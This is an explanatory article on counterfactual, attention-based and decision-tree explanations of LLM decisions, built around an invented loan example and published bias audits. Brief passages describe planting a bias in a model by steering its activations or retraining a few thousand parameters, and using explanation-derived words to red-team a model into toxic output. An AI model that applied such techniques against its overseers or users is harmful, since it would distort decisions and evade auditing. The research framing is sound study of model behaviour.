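# Explaining language model decisions with counterfactuals, attention weights and decision trees

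## What an explanation of a model's answer has to do

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Organisations use LLMs to make or prepare decisions, such as whom to interview, which patient to see first, or whether to grant a loan. People who depend on the answer may want to know why the model gave it. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to tell them.

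Three of that field's techniques work on LLMs in different ways. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have made the model answer differently. An attention display shades the input words according to attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that measure how much one position in the text draws on another. A surrogate model is a simple model, here a small decision tree, that a researcher fits to the LLM's answers and then examines instead of the LLM.

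### From text to decision

Before an LLM processes a text, software cuts it into tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier that token is to come next. A formula called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out:

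$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "approve" with a logit of 2 and "refuse" with a logit of 1. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At $T = 0.5$ they are 88% and 12%, and as $T$ approaches zero the probability of "approve" approaches 100%. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. Strictly speaking, the model's output is therefore a distribution over tokens, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues at length, and any single answer is a draw from it.

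When a model samples its answer at random, part of the true explanation for a refused loan may be luck. Researchers usually remove this randomness first, so they can treat the model as a function $f$ that takes a text $x$ and returns one decision, $f(x)$. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, did this with mortgage applications and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model whose internals anyone can download. They blocked every token except two letters, one for approval and one for denial, and took whichever had the higher logit. The gap between the two logits also measured how close the decision was. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, set the temperature to zero, so that the software always took the most likely token. They had four open models write a short answer in a fixed format and read the decision from one line of that answer.

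The function $f$ includes everything held constant, including the instructions around the application, the temperature and the version of the model. Strictly, changing any of these creates a new function to explain, and providers do change them. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses to which a customer's software sends requests) every hour for more than four months. At several providers, they detected roughly one or two likely changes per endpoint per year. An explanation may therefore describe a model that the provider has since replaced.

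$f$ is also not perfectly steady at temperature zero. Logits fluctuate between identical requests because providers process many customers' requests together and on different chips. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the fluctuation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Probabilities in that middle range occur close to the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different answers. Counterfactual explanations are the most affected, because the smallest change that flips an answer moves the input only just past the boundary.

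### An invented lender

Nobody knows the full decision boundary of a real LLM, so the following example is an invented case with a clear rule.

A lender uses an LLM to decide on loans. Each application lists the applicant's yearly income in thousands, home district and years in the current job. The model approves applicants from district A at an income of 40 or more. Applicants from district B need 55. Years in the job make no difference to the answer. As a function:

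$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if district A and income} \geq 40 \\ \text{approve} & \text{if district B and income} \geq 55 \\ \text{refuse} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Incomes in both districts are spread evenly from 20 to 100, and one applicant in ten lives in district B. The model has refused a loan to an applicant who lives in B and has an income of 45, and the applicant wants an explanation. The model would have approved the loan if the applicant had the same income but lived in district A. Neither the applicant nor the lender knows the rule.

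The set-up is simpler than real lending. Tripathy and Buckmann note that LLMs are not standard as standalone credit models and typically do worse than established models on tables of numbers. They could be used for the parts of an application written as free text.

### Who can see what

How much one can learn about $f$ depends on one's access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access with three terms from software testing. With black-box access, one can send inputs of one's choice and read the outputs. White-box access is full access, including the model's parameters, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is between the two and can include the probabilities of the output tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints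 on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return some of these probabilities on request.

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the developer of a model typically has white-box access, and an outside regulator who arrives after an incident has only black-box access. A company that rents the model falls between the two, with its own logs and prompts but not the model's internals. The refused applicant has only one input and one output. Counterfactuals and surrogate trees need only black-box access, though they may need many queries. Attention weights need the internals, so a bank that rents a closed model cannot show them.

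*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. It also describes an advantage over auditing people, because an auditor can put the same case to an AI system repeatedly and the results show how it would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that such testing is not enough, because there are too many possible inputs to cover and a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

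Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment partly supports them. They built 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or with White Americans, and found no difference in the decisions. They then took the average difference between the model's internal numbers for the two groups and added multiples of it to those numbers while the model processed single applications. At sensitive layers this reversed nearly all decisions, mostly in one direction only. The result is evidence that the decisions are fragile, but not that applicants are treated unfairly, because no lender would alter the model's internal numbers this way. Tripathy and Buckmann could also give the model a consistent bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters.

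### One answer or the whole model

A local explanation covers one answer, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. In the lender example, "this applicant would have needed 55" is local and the pair of thresholds is global. Counterfactuals and attention displays are local. A decision tree is usually global, though a tree fitted to inputs close to a single case is local.

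A true local explanation can mislead when someone generalises from it. For example, an applicant in district A with an income of 50 who heard that the bank requires 55 would not apply, even though they would qualify. A global explanation of an LLM can only cover a stated set of inputs, such as loan applications of this form, because the same model also writes poems and debugs code.

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) covers both local explanation and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside the network. Attention displays have a little in common with mechanistic interpretability because they show internal quantities, but they serve mostly as local explanations.

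### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the lender's letter gives a short time in the current job as the reason for the refusal. Most readers would accept that, but it is false, because job tenure plays no part in $f$. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the field's standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's answer. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

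Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that nobody can test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight is wrong about what the model relied on.

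Since no one can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers use proxies to judge explanations of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the proxies to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, which justifies judging a surrogate model by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original. The second is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, which justifies deleting the supposedly important words and checking whether the answer changes.

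*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that LLMs break all three. The same input can give different outputs, and removing a comma can change an answer. Models also still predict a review's sentiment after every word that carried sentiment has been removed.

The invented lender shows how the first assumption fails even for a perfectly steady model. One LLM might respond to the name of district B, while another might respond to the low average income there and apply a stricter standard to any poor district. The two would give identical answers to any number of ordinary loan applications from A and B, yet a court might care a good deal which reason was behind them. Black-box methods can at best be faithful to $f$, that is, to what changes the answer. They do not show how the model arrives at it.

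Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs. They apply the same caution to models that are said to be readable by design. Even if a decision tree is easy to read, the claim that it describes the LLM needs its own test.

### What people want an explanation for

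Some users want to predict the model's answers. A loan officer, for example, may want to know which applications it will approve before sending them in. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well a person or program can predict the model's answers to new inputs when given the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), LLMs' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict those answers, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But someone can predict a model well without knowing what matters most about it. A person who believed that the lender's threshold was 40 for everybody would seldom be wrong, because few applicants live in B and have incomes between 40 and 55.

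The refused applicant more likely wants to contest the decision, and European law gives some support for this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must let the person understand which personal data went into the decision and how, and must let them challenge the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to state how far different data would have led to a different result, which comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation.

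The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, which the organisation using the system must provide (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring of individuals. The amended timetable postpones the rules for systems on that list to 2 December 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*), so the right will probably apply to few decisions before then.

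To help people catch an error, an explanation has to expose it, for example by showing that the model misread 45 as 15. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer should therefore often look wrong, but fluent explanations tend to look right even then. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found LLMs' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was incorrect.

Bias is even harder to see from one case, because it is a difference between cases. Agarwal and colleagues looked for it in a setting much like the invented one. They gave four models 8,373 real American mortgage applications, each in two versions with the same applicant finances. One version used data from the application's own neighbourhood, where minority residents were concentrated, and the other used data from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood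 version significantly more often. The widest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York (54.7% against 34.0%). The fourth model showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions, it tended to list more reasons for the minority one. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters. The paired neighbourhoods matched in relative income only to within 10%, so income differences may explain a little of the gap.

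Other audits have had different results. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models in hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after statistical correction, although their method did detect disparities they had planted. A model can respond to a neighbourhood's minority share but not to a name, or the reverse. An audit for bias therefore has to vary the input that affects the model's answer, or use a technique that identifies that input.

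For the applicant with an income of 45 in district B, a counterfactual explanation would show an altered application that the model approves, with either a higher income or a different district. An attention display would show the original application with some words shaded more darkly, perhaps the income, the district or both, but it wouldn't show whether either counted for or against the loan. A decision tree would show a few yes-or-no questions that lead to the refusal. These would include income and, if the tree is detailed enough, the district.

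## Finding the smallest change that changes the answer

The refused applicant would have received the loan with an income of 55 or an address in district A. Anyone explaining the refusal with a counterfactual has to find such changes without knowing the lender's rule, then choose which one to report.

### The formula and its legal purpose

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed reporting the smallest change that works. In their example, an applicant learns that the bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. If $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the changed one, the task is

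$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where $d$ is a distance, a number for how far apart two inputs are. Wachter and colleagues combined the goal and the condition into one expression that a computer can minimise:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is a numerical score and $y'$ is the desired score. The first term is a penalty for missing $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. One finds the best $x'$ for a small $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to $y'$. In the loan example, let approval be 1 and refusal be 0. Leaving the application unchanged then gives a total of $\lambda$. Raising the income to 55 removes the penalty and leaves only the distance, which is about 0.04 on the scale used below. The unchanged application therefore has the lowest total until $\lambda$ passes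 about 0.04, after which the higher income does.

Wachter and colleagues solved the second formula with an optimiser normally used to train neural networks. It follows slopes, so the score and the input both have to vary gradually. A yes-or-no answer has no slope to follow because the lender's answer is "refuse" at both 45 and 54. The gap between an LLM's logits for "approve" and "refuse" could serve as a gradual score, but the text changes only in whole tokens. For LLMs, researchers therefore mostly use the first formula and look for $x'$ by trial and error.

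The proposal had a legal motive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a binding right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues held that it gave them no binding right to an explanation, which it mentions only in a non-binding recital. But someone who does not know which data mattered may have to check thousands of records for mistakes before contesting a decision. A counterfactual narrows the search. If it involves income, and the bank has the wrong income on file, the applicant has grounds for a challenge without the bank having to disclose its model. A 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on automated credit checks has since taken the law further than Wachter and colleagues thought it went.

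### What makes a counterfactual good

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives a different answer when it receives the changed input in a fresh query. One query is enough to check this, or a few if the model's answers vary. Researchers who test many counterfactuals report the share that are valid, often called the flip rate.

Minimality is how close a valid counterfactual comes to the smallest change that would have worked. An income of 90 is a valid counterfactual for the refused applicant, but it is 35 more than the applicant needs. If the closest counterfactual changes someone's race, we can also conclude that race mattered to the model's answer, because otherwise changing the race back would give a closer counterfactual that still worked.

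Wachter and colleagues used this reasoning on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One Black student had an exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. In the closest counterfactual with an average prediction, the student was White and had an exam score of 33.5. This is evidence that the prediction depended on race. However, Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They expected large-scale statistics to work better for assessing bias than explanations of single decisions.

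A counterfactual is realistic if the changed input could exist and a person could make the change. Without a check on realism, the smallest change can be absurd. An early run of the law school experiment, with a poorly chosen distance measure, changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and gave another an average of −1.6. Domnich, Välja and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactuals on several qualities, including feasibility, meaning how practical and realistic the suggested actions are. Average feasibility ratings ranged from 1.3 to 5.1 on a six-point scale, although many of the scenarios came from actual counterfactual algorithms. For text, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, list fluency as the counterpart of realism.

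Realism matters for a technical reason too. Finding the smallest change that alters a model's answer is also how researchers build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. In images, the alterations can be too small for a person to see. Such changes are valid and minimal, but an applicant would learn nothing useful from them.

Diversity is how much counterfactuals for the same input differ from one another. Wachter and colleagues got a varied set by starting the optimiser from different random points, which often led it to different solutions. Diversity conflicts with minimality because, barring ties, at most one counterfactual in the set can be the smallest change.

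### How far is district A from district B?

Everything in the formula depends on $d$, and applications mix numbers with categories. A common choice is Gower's distance, which the statistician John Gower published in 1971. With equal weights, as in *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024), it is an average over the $p$ features of the input:

$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} d_k, \qquad d_k = \begin{cases} |x_k - x'_k| / R_k & \text{if feature } k \text{ is a number} \\ 0 \text{ or } 1 & \text{if feature } k \text{ is a category} \end{cases}$$

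$R_k$ is the range of feature $k$ in the data. A categorical feature contributes 0 if its value is the same in both inputs and 1 if it differs. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses this distance to judge counterfactuals that LLMs write about their own answers.

The loan application has three features: income, district and years in the job. Incomes run from 20 to 100, a range of 80. Raising the income from 45 to 55 counts as a change of $(10/80)/3$, or about 0.04. Changing the district from B to A counts as $1/3$, or about 0.33. Both edits change the answer, but the income edit is one-eighth the size, so the smallest-change rule returns it. The applicant is correctly told that an income of 55 would have been enough, but not that the lender treats the two districts differently.

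The result follows from how Gower's distance treats categories. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) explains that a category contributes either the minimum or the maximum possible distance, which gives categories more weight than numbers. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) treats this as a known bias. It makes categories dominate when a statistician sorts people into groups, and it also means that changing a category adds a lot of distance in a search for the smallest change. Race, sex and district are all categories, so the search is least likely to change the features that matter most in a discrimination case.

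Other distances give other answers for the same applicant. In the following table, the plain difference codes the districts as 0 and 1.

| Distance | Income 45 to 55 | District B to A | Edit returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference, income in thousands | 10 | 1 | District |
| Plain difference, income in millions | 0.01 | 1 | Income |
| Number of features changed | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Gower's distance | 0.04 | 0.33 | Income |
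| Difference divided by median absolute deviation | 0.5 | Undefined | Income |

With plain differences, the explanation depends on whether the bank records income in thousands or millions. The last row shows the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended as a first choice. It divides each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the middle one. Half of all incomes lie within 20 of the median of 60, so the income edit has a distance of $10/20$. Nine applicants in ten live in A, so the median absolute deviation for district is zero, and the formula divides by zero. In the law school experiment, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at each of its two values and kept the closer result.

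A better formula does not entirely solve the problem. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the spread of values in the data cannot put different features on a common scale, because it does not show how hard a change is for a particular person. For example, someone who can switch to a better-paid job immediately may find it easier to earn $5,000 more than to stay in the same job for another six months, while someone who would need six months of gruelling work to get that raise would do better to wait.

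Barocas and colleagues also point out that one action can change several features. A new job that raises income also resets job tenure to zero. This doesn't matter for the invented lender, which ignores tenure, but with a lender that rewards it, an applicant could reach exactly the income in the letter and be refused again. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such links between features because an accurate causal model is hard to build. They suggested that a lender could instead promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. That would also protect the applicant if the provider replaced the model in the meantime.

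### Searching through text

An LLM usually receives an application as text. The usual distance between two texts is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, often divided by the length of the original. If the application reads "I live in district B and earn 45 thousand", both counterfactuals replace one word, so they are equally far from the original, although their Gower distances differ widely. The explanation then depends on which edit the search tries first.

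A program can't test every possible edit, because a text of 100 words and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 5 million ways to replace one word and more than 10 trillion ways to replace two. Most methods therefore begin by choosing which words to change. With white-box access, a program can compute how much a small change in the model's internal numbers for each word would affect the answer. With black-box access, it can delete one word at a time and measure how much the answer's probability changes, if the provider reveals that probability. The program then alters the most influential words, runs the model on each new version, and keeps the smallest edit that changes the answer. Because it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible edits, a smaller one that also changes the answer may well exist.

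The simplest change is to delete words. Wang and colleagues describe Martens and Provost's 2014 method, which finds a minimal set of words whose removal reverses a prediction. Deleting the number 45 can show that the model responds to it, but cannot show that replacing it with 55 would have reversed the prediction.

Word substitution replaces words with alternatives from a list, such as opposites from a dictionary. This suits film reviews, where "good" has an obvious opposite. According to Wang and colleagues, the approach is limited to tasks that depend on the meaning of words. For a loan application, someone would have to supply the alternatives, such as lists of incomes and districts, and explanations would never include a cue missing from those lists.

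In infilling, a second language model chooses the replacement words. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, first trained such a model to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given answer. To explain a prediction, their program blanks out the most influential words, gives the second model the desired answer, collects 15 ways of filling the gaps, and tests each version on the model being explained. It varies the share of blanked words between 0 and 55% to find the smallest share that still changes the answer. If no version changes the answer, the program continues from the three most promising versions, for up to three rounds.

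The explained models were RoBERTa classifiers, which are small by today's standards. The edits changed the answer for all film reviews in the test, 99% of newsgroup posts and about 92% of reading-comprehension questions. On average they altered 17% of the words in a review and 33% in a reading passage. When Ross and colleagues blanked out words at random instead of choosing them first, the share for reviews rose to 26%. Each edit took about 15 seconds. The search would be expensive with an LLM that charges for every query, and choosing words the way Ross and colleagues did requires white-box access.

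The most recent approach is to ask an LLM to rewrite the whole text so that it would get the other answer. This takes one prompt, and the result usually reads well. But the method doesn't limit how much the LLM changes, and someone still has to run the rewrite through the model being explained to check that the answer changes. People can also write counterfactuals by hand. Wang and colleagues report a study in which writing and checking one counterfactual took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80.

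An edit often changes several things at once, whichever method produces it. In an example from Ross and colleagues, a letter-writer promises to meet Ann and her children at the train station, and the model answers that they will travel by train. To get the answer "on foot", MiCE replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot" and changed the writer's "town" to a "town house". This removed the station, introduced a new meeting place, and put the words of the new answer in the text, and any of these changes could have changed the prediction.

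It is hard to change only one thing in a text. Suppose the loan applicant wrote "I live in district B, ten minutes from the river market." If an edit changes only the district letter, the address may no longer make sense, and the model could respond to the contradiction. If the edit also changes the market, it introduces two new cues instead of one. An LLM asked to rewrite the text may also correct the spelling or make the tone more confident, and the model might approve the loan for that reason. To find out which changes mattered, one can undo them one at a time and query the model again. If changes matter only in combination, one has to test combinations, and ten changes have 1,024 of them. Without this step, the inference from the law school example fails, because a change of race in an edit shows that race mattered only if the edit contains no unnecessary changes.

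### Many valid edits, one letter

Real data usually offers far more than two counterfactuals to choose from. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran a range of published algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the applicant's bank account status, another changed only their other investments, a third changed all fourteen features, including sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. Goethals and colleagues note that a lender could get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. Other researchers they cite found that a lender can also keep chosen features out, so a bank could hide discrimination without telling applicants anything false.

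In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define cherry-picking as reporting a counterfactual that is not the best one by the lender's own stated measure. They then show that a lender can get round this definition by choosing the measure after seeing the counterfactuals. In their example, a woman has five possible counterfactuals. The one with the fewest changed features alters her income and her gender. By a standard distance on rescaled features, the best one, by a narrow margin of 1.025 to 1.044, alters her income, job type and age but not her gender. The lender can pick this harmless one and then announce the second measure.

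An auditor would find it hard to detect a provider that avoids counterfactuals involving sensitive features. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed to report whichever counterfactual changed the fewest features, but in fact avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Even though the auditor could rerun the stated procedure in full, none of the first ten cases revealed the omission, and only eight of the first hundred did. Chance differences between runs of the same algorithm also made the omission harder to detect. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search that avoided the sensitive features made fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one. Hinns and colleagues conclude that setting rules in advance would do more good than trying to detect manipulation afterwards.

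Even if the invented lender applies Gower's distance in good faith, no letter to a refused applicant in district B will mention the district. An applicant with the lowest income, 20, needs 35 more, which is a distance of $(35/80)/3$, or about 0.15. That is less than half the distance for changing the district. The bias shows only when people compare letters, because refused applicants in A learn that they needed an income of 40, while those in B learn that they needed 55.

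### Getting the district into the explanation

One remedy is to report several diverse counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommended this, mainly because the person may be unable to make the closest change. The refused applicant would then read that the bank would have approved the loan at an income of 55, or at the present income with an address in A, which is grounds for a complaint. The counterfactuals must change different features, because an applicant who is given incomes of 55, 60 and 70 learns no more than one who is given only 55.

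Barocas and colleagues see a commercial obstacle, because enough varied counterfactuals eventually reveal the model. The invented lender would reveal its whole rule in just two letters, by giving an income counterfactual to one refused applicant in each district. Under European law, a company can no longer decide by itself to withhold such information as a trade secret. According to the Court of Justice, it must give the information to the responsible authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

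Another remedy is to fix some features and search only over the rest. Lenders have good reason to fix features such as age and place of birth, because applicants can't change them. But this also keeps sensitive features out of every explanation, which was the hidden preference in the simulation by Hinns and colleagues. An auditor can instead fix income and job tenure and let only the district vary. For the applicant with an income of 45, the search must then return the move to A. But the auditor has to suspect the district beforehand and pick the right cases. The move changes the decision for only about 43% of refused applicants in B, those with incomes from 40 up to 55. For the rest the search finds nothing, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that the district doesn't affect decisions.

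A third remedy replaces the single point with a region of inputs that all get the other answer. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, credit this method to Maragno and colleagues (2024). The method returns a lower and an upper bound for each feature. In an experiment with house prices, the benefit to users was clearer for such ranges than for single points. A region also leaves some margin for an LLM's fluctuations near the boundary, because an applicant can aim for the middle of the range instead of exactly 55.

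For the refused applicant, one such region contains every application with an income from 55 to 100, either district and any number of years in the job. It correctly shows that job tenure makes no difference there. It also suggests that the district makes no difference, which is true above 55 but false for this applicant. A second region, with incomes from 40 to 100 in district A only, would reveal the bias. Someone must therefore still choose which region to report, as they had to choose which point. A region is also harder to verify, because one query can confirm a point, but black-box queries can never rule out exceptions within a region of an LLM's inputs.

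## Counterfactuals for long prompts, generated text and agents

The refused applicant's form has three fields, and the lender's answer is yes or no. A doctor may give a language model a page of notes, or a newsroom may ask it for a whole article. A long prompt has too many words to edit one at a time, and an article, unlike a yes-or-no answer, has no opposite that an edit could produce. The output may also differ between runs of the same prompt.

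### Editing phrases in a long prompt

*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a tool that edits phrases instead of single words. It first uses grammar software to find which words depend on which. In "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", deleting "in" but keeping "neck" would make the sentence ungrammatical, so the tool treats "in the neck" as one segment. It divides the sentence into seven segments and applies rules about which can be deleted. For example, if "pain" is deleted, "intense" must be deleted too.

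Cheng and colleagues tried this on 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, textbooks and news. A sentence typically yielded about 46 shortened versions, and a grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of them. Users can replace a segment instead of deleting it. They can type their own alternatives or choose from an LLM's suggestions, some of which keep the meaning and some of which change it.

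The user then sets a condition for the output, such as containing the name of a drug. The tool runs each version of the prompt five times and records how often the output meets the condition. KernelSHAP, a standard method, then scores each segment by how much it raises or lowers that frequency. The user can also pick a few segments and group the versions by whether they contain those segments.

The invented lender shows why the grouping is needed. Suppose someone tests two changes to the refused application, separately and together:

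| | Income 45 | Income 55 |
|---|---|---|
| District B | Refuse | Approve |
| District A | Approve | Approve |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which average each change's effect over all possible orders of the changes. Here either change gets the applicant the loan if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so each scores 0.5. The grouped results show that one change is enough, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the applicant needs both.

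Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the tool with an exam question about a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has a urinary infection. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, correctly chose the drug nitrofurantoin. It usually still chose it in shortened versions that kept both the stage of pregnancy and the main symptom, but in 20 of them it chose the drug less than half the time. Doctors should not give this drug at 38 weeks. Changing 22 weeks to 38 made the model recommend it less often, but the model still recommended it in some versions, an error that its correct answer to the original question did not reveal.

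In the user study, eight people had 20 minutes to explain GPT-3.5's answer to a question that required combining several facts. All had used LLMs before, and seven knew other explanation methods. Nearly all looked for versions of the prompt that produced a different answer and sorted them by length, in effect searching by hand for the smallest change. One participant found that removing two seemingly irrelevant segments made the model answer wrongly. On a five-point scale, participants rated the tool 4.62 for exploring what-if questions but 3.75 for explaining why the model gave its answer. Two had trouble interpreting the KernelSHAP scores. The ratings measure how useful the tool seemed, and the study had no comparison tool, so it doesn't show whether participants understood the model better than they would have by editing the prompt themselves.

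### Explaining a property of the output

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. A second program, a classifier, reads each generated text and rates one property, such as toxicity or political slant. Because the texts vary, they run the prompt $n$ times and combine the ratings, for example by averaging them:

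$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the texts that the LLM generates from prompt $x$, and $c$ is the classifier's rating. If $s(x)$ is above a chosen threshold, an explanation is a set of words or sentences whose removal brings $s(x)$ below that threshold. Removing only part of the set must not be enough.

In one example, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and their average sentiment was negative. Removing "horrible" from the prompt made the average positive, so "horrible" is an explanation for the negative sentiment. However, many of the new stories were still negative. Someone who wanted almost no negative stories would have set a different threshold and got a different explanation, or none.

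The search replaces one word at a time with underscores and scores each version. It then tries combinations of words, smaller ones first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. Goethals and colleagues tested it on two small open models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and OLMo 2 with one billion.

For political slant, the models wrote articles from news headlines, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. An explanation had to bring the share of right-leaning articles below five in ten. One headline read "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", and both models wrote right-leaning articles from it in eight runs out of ten. With OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced the number of right-leaning articles to zero, but masking "to" also reduced it to one. A drop that large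 is unlikely to be chance, and since "to" has no political content, the blank itself may have affected the output.

Ten runs are also too few for headlines near the threshold. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time, and masking any one of its words makes no difference. There is still a 17% chance that a masked version leads to right-leaning articles in fewer than five of its ten runs. With ten words to try, there is an 84% chance that at least one irrelevant word is wrongly accepted as an explanation.

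Patterns across many headlines are better evidence. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines, and searched for them in more than 21,000 new headlines. The 100 headlines with the most of these words led OLMo to write right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time, against 38.3% for 100 random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", reduced the share to 31.4%. But the researchers did not try replacing other words in the same headlines, so some of the drop may come from rewording in general.

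An experiment on negative stories, where the search masked whole sentences, did include such a control. The original prompts had an average negativity score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations reduced it to 0.28, and paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the reduction therefore came from paraphrasing any sentences, although about a third of the random sentences were also in the explanations.

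Toxic output was so rare that each prompt was run 100 times. The explanations were then used for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. New prompts built from words in the explanations made OLMo produce toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from any words in the most toxic prompts and 0.6% for ordinary prompts from the dataset. Choosing words from toxic prompts clearly raised the rate, but using the explanations to choose them added little.

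For a prompt of 500 words, masking each word in turn and running every version 100 times takes 50,000 generations. Masking every pair of words takes more than 12 million. Searching by sentence first, and then by word within the sentences that matter, would take far fewer generations.

The search also finds nothing if the model behaves the same way whatever the prompt. An empty result can therefore mean that a slant comes from the model rather than the wording, or that the search ran out of time.

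### Did the edit change the answer, or did chance?

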